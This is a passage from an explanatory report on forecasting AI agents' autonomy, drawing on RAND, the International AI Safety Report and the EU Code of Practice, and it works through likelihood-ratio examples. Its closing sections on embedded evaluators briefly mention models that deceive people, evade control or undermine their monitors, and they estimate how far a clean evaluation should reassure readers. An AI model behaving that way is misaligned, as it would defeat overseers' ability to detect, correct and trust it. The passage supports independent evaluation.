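| Claude Code, users with 750 sessions | Late 2025 to early 2026 | No manual approval in more than 40% of sessions | Anthropic |
| Customers' agents on Anthropic's API | Late 2025 to early 2026 | A person seemed to be involved in 73% of actions | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, new sessions on several plans | From August 2026 | An automated check replaces manual approval by default | Anthropic |
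| OpenAI's researchers | October 2026 | Agents finished 35% of tasks of four to eight human hours without help | OpenAI |
| Basic charts at Epoch AI | October 2026 | Partly automated | Hong and colleagues |

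## How official assessments use these sources, and how to combine them

Ministers and regulators usually get this evidence through assessments written by experts. Examples from 2026 include a RAND assessment and the International AI Safety Report. The European Union has also begun to ask AI companies for their own forecasts.

### RAND's ratings

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that people often cite in arguments about when AGI will arrive. One is scaling laws, the formulas that relate computing and data to a model's performance.

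| Signal | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing used for training | High | Capability needs computing but also needs other things |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may break if methods or tests change |
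| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Experts disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

According to a note under the table, the ratings measure "the consistency and independence of each signal", not how accurately it predicts dates. A "high" rating for investment therefore doesn't mean that investment is a good predictor of AGI. The computing power used to train AI, for example, has grown quickly and steadily since 2010, but nobody knows how much of it AGI would need.

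The rating for capital investment is hard to defend even on these terms. Spending has been consistent, but a high score for independence is hard to reconcile with RAND's own warning about circularity.

Forecasts that move to earlier dates have a similar weakness, because the forecasters read the same news about the same models. Between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The steady movement also suggests that both groups reacted too slowly, because a forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year should name it now. Some forecasters have since moved to later dates, including Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, who went from about 2027 to about 2030.

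The table has no row for capability tests or field evidence, which matter most for autonomous deployment. Sarma and colleagues treat these separately, as indicators to watch. They suggest that planners who assume AGI is far off should reconsider if agents can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against policies that take effect automatically at such a threshold. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single milestone changed policy much, partly because people dispute what each one means when it arrives.

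### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report for governments facing what they call an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations.

It uses each kind of evidence for a fairly narrow question. Investment and company announcements help to show whether developers will have enough computing. Meta's $65 billion and OpenAI's $500 billion spending plans, for instance, support the claim that computing can keep growing until about 2030. Bengio and colleagues don't infer from these sums that AGI is near, and they expect companies to cut spending sharply if revenue disappoints. The projection for computing is also imprecise. In one passage the largest training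 runs grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another they grow about 3,000-fold. At the current rate of fivefold growth a year, those increases would take about three and five years respectively.

Bengio and colleagues base their rate of progress on test results, using METR's 80% time horizon, which was then about 30 minutes and doubling every seven months. On that trend, agents would complete projects of several hours by 2027 or 2028 and of several days by 2030. Agents probably reached the several-hour mark early. By September 2026 the best model had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If its 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, as in METR's original study, it was 7 to 10 hours. Bengio and colleagues add that even an 80% success rate is probably too low for autonomous deployment in many professions.

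Official assessments use field evidence to estimate the delay between capability and use. Software developers adopted coding assistants widely within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match doctors' diagnoses in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training.

The report then sets out four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

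| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can operate a computer and correct some of their errors | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many digital tasks that take people a month, with people setting the general direction | Moore's law |
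| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities. A planner can check whether a policy would work in each, but nobody can score the scenarios as forecasts.

People would also find it hard to agree on which scenario had happened. If METR's time horizon keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach a working month in spring 2027. On test results alone, that would put AI in the third scenario almost three years early. Yet in October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks without help, which seems closer to the first scenario. Two people could choose different scenarios for models from the same year because one relied on test scores and the other on usage records.

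### Forecasts that companies owe to regulators

AI companies normally choose whether to publish a forecast and what it covers. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) removes some of that choice for the companies that sign it. CSET describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others drafted the Code's safety chapter, which applies to models that could cause large-scale harm.

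Under the Code, a company sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Before it releases a model, it must also describe how it intends to develop that model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems, and how later versions may differ. At least once a year, it has to check that its safety measures suit the way it expects to build and sell models over the following twelve months.

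The Code also lists sources companies can use to analyse a risk, such as market analyses, expert interviews, and forecasts of trends in computing, data and energy. When companies estimate dates, they must make their best efforts to learn from released models. In July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office discussed with signatories how records of real use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

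A forecast that a company gives a regulator has a different bias from a roadmap. The company gains little from sounding bold and may prefer a late date, because an early one invites questions about whether its safeguards will be ready. So if a company tells investors to expect a capability in 2027 but tells the AI Office to expect it in 2030, the gap is informative. The AI Office could notice it, but outsiders usually couldn't, because the confidential parts of companies' submissions aren't published.

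The Code's weak point is that its measures on timelines don't require anyone to check old estimates against what happened, and signatories' plans are explicitly subject to change. The closest it comes is requiring safety margins to allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can do that properly only if somebody has kept a record of earlier assessments and how they turned out.

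AI companies' safety frameworks mostly depend on what a model can do, not on a date. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, treats the ability to carry out AI research autonomously as a threshold for stronger protections. METR's (2025) template for such frameworks, which draws mainly on the Code, includes a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers.

A threshold only works if someone notices when a model crosses it. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all agreed, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed with them, at 95% confidence. The respondents also worked for a company with an interest in the answer, although few other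 people had used the model as much.

### Combining evidence that overlaps

RAND's report and the International AI Safety Report agree on a good deal, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. Both use METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's computing figures. RAND was among the organisations that reviewed the International AI Safety Report, whose chair, Bengio, also chaired one of the groups behind the EU Code. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of RAND's text, although human researchers directed and checked the work. Because of this overlap, both reports could make the same mistake.

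Commercial sources overlap more, because analysts read vendors' roadmaps and investors read both. Multiplying likelihood ratios still works in such a case, provided that the assessor uses this rule:

ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether, by the end of 2028, at least half of the large insurers in some country will let an AI agent pay small claims without an employee approving each payment. (Every number in this example is invented.) The leading vendor has promised such an agent for 2027 in its published roadmap. The assessor thinks there is a 60% chance the vendor would make this promise if the answer is yes and a 40% chance if it is no, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5.

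An analyst firm then forecasts that most insurers will adopt the agent. Once a roadmap exists, analysts usually repeat it. They would do so 88% of the time if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, a ratio of only 1.1. Without a roadmap, they would make the forecast 10% of the time either way. Someone who saw the analyst's forecast but didn't know about the roadmap would have to average over both possibilities:

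(0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.10) ÷ (0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.10) = 0.568 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 1.5

So a reader who has seen nothing else should give the analyst's forecast a ratio of 1.5, but one who has already counted the roadmap should give it only 1.1. A reader who counts the forecast first should then give the roadmap 1.1, and will reach the same combined ratio.

The assessor starts from a 10% probability and has three more pieces of evidence. The vendor and its rivals have spent heavily on data centres. The agent has done well on a test using old claims. Usage records from several insurers show that employees hardly ever overrule the agent and that two of the insurers now let it make payments without approval.

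| Evidence | Ratio, given the rows above | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | 10% |
| Vendor's roadmap | 1.5 | 14% |
| Analyst's forecast | 1.1 | 15% |
| Spending | 1.2 | 18% |
| Test result | 2 | 31% |
| Field evidence | 2.5 | 52% |

If the assessor had mistakenly treated the analyst as independent and used 1.5 again, the result would have been 60%, which is eight percentage points higher with no new information.

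The result is more sensitive to the field evidence. If the records came only from the vendor's favourite customers, the assessor might give them a ratio of 1.2, making the final probability 35%. If they showed that insurers had tried unapproved payments and gone back to approving them, a ratio of 0.4 would lower it to 15%, despite the good test result. With the original ratios, starting at 20% instead of 10% would give 71%.

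Since nobody can measure these ratios precisely, the assessor should try several plausible sets of values and report the range of results. The calculation is still useful because it makes the assessor state what each source adds to the ones before it. The test and the usage records may also overlap, for example if the insurers chose this agent because of its score.

The assessor also has to count evidence that points the other way, including the absence of announcements. If four other vendors sell to the same insurers and none has promised an unattended agent, the table should include that. An assessor who counts only supporting evidence is multiplying only likelihood ratios greater than one, and could reach almost any probability by collecting enough of them.

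### How likely is likely enough?

Sarma and colleagues describe a dispute over what governments should do while it is uncertain when very capable AI will arrive. One side wants governments to prepare for an early arrival, because dangerous systems may go into use without safeguards if very capable AI appears in the early 2030s and nobody is ready. This side argues that if it doesn't appear until 2050, governments will have spent money early on testing and technical staff that would be useful anyway.

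The other side replies that precautions have drawbacks that are hard to see. Early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hinder open-source developers and delay defensive uses of AI, and nobody can measure how much research they prevent. And if the possible catastrophe is large enough, the argument for precautions can justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

The two sides can hold these views and agree completely on the probability. A precaution that costs the same whether or not the event happens is worthwhile when

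probability of the event > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

The first side argues that the loss is large, and the second that the cost is larger than it looks. Their disagreement is therefore about the right-hand side of the inequality, though it may sound like one about dates.

Suppose the insurance regulator has two options. It can spend $5 million on a team to test claims agents, which would prevent $100 million of losses if insurers stop approving payments. The team is worth hiring if the probability of that is above 5%, so it was worth hiring even at the starting estimate of 10%. The regulator can also introduce a licence, which would cost insurers and their customers $60 million and prevent $110 million of losses in the same case. The licence is worth introducing only if the probability is above about 55%, so at 52% the regulator should hold off. The assessor who counted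 the roadmap twice would have recommended the licence.

The inequality also limits the argument from catastrophe, because it counts only the loss that a measure would prevent. A possible trillion-dollar disaster doesn't justify spending anything on a rule that would do nothing to avert it. For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts of how an event's probability would change under different policies. A government can learn very little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular law would make the event less likely.

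Assessors sometimes build caution into the probability itself. An assessor who believes 10% but reports 30% to be safe makes the reader's decision about how cautious to be, and a reader who then adds their own margin will be cautious twice. Under the EU Code, a company gives its estimate of when a model will reach the next tier and separately explains the safety margin it used to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

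The decision also depends on how long a precaution takes to set up. Sarma and colleagues would have security measures respond to models' demonstrated capabilities before the models are widely used, because a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Policies for workers can respond to measured effects on jobs and wages. But retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to legislate, so a government that starts on them only when unemployment rises will be late.

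### Better evidence from companies

OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 would be much more informative if an outside grader judged whether the company had met it. OpenAI and the grader could agree now on the kinds of task, the success rate that counts as a pass and the amount of human help allowed. The grader would choose the specific tasks, keep them secret and publish the result on the agreed date.

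In the earlier example about OpenAI's research intern, the company's own announcement had a ratio of about 1.4, which raised a 50% estimate to 58%. Suppose an outside grader would pass the agents 80% of the time if they can usually finish multi-day tasks and 10% of the time if they can't. A pass would have a ratio of 8 and raise the 50% estimate to 89%, while a fail would lower it to 18%. The grader could also test a model the company had decided not to release, so outsiders would know whether the company missed its launch because the model lacked the capability.

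A single target yields only one forecast that can be scored, so Sarma and colleagues also propose regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would reveal forecasters' biases much faster. In an exercise that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on a mathematics test. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

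Outside evaluators need access to unreleased models, and they began to get more of it in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies let METR examine their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR could disclose only the private information that the companies approved. It plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a company has released anything, so that it can cover models that never reach the public.

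Anthropic then pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had this access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

OpenAI's version is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, with access to agreed areas. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad the scheme exists but finds that it doesn't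 meet Altman's commitment. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

These projects mostly study whether models deceive people or evade control, not when agents will act without approval. The most useful part for forecasting may be Apollo Research's work on models used inside OpenAI, because the public has no records of how much freedom the strongest agents get there. Evaluators there could count the consequential actions agents take without a person's approval. A single four-month visit may be too short to show a trend, but repeated visits could show one.

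How much a clean report should reassure readers depends on what the evaluators could see. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model sometimes undermines its monitors. If evaluators with full access would catch this 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean report lowers the probability to 17%. If narrow access cut their detection rate to 20%, a clean report would lower the probability only to 44%. Readers can tell which case applies only if the evaluators are allowed to describe their working conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

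METR now works inside both companies and produces the time horizons that RAND and the International AI Safety Report rely on. Although its staff may be the best people for each job, a blind spot at METR could affect all of this evidence at once. An assessor who has already counted METR's time horizon should therefore give its findings from inside the companies a ratio somewhat closer to 1.
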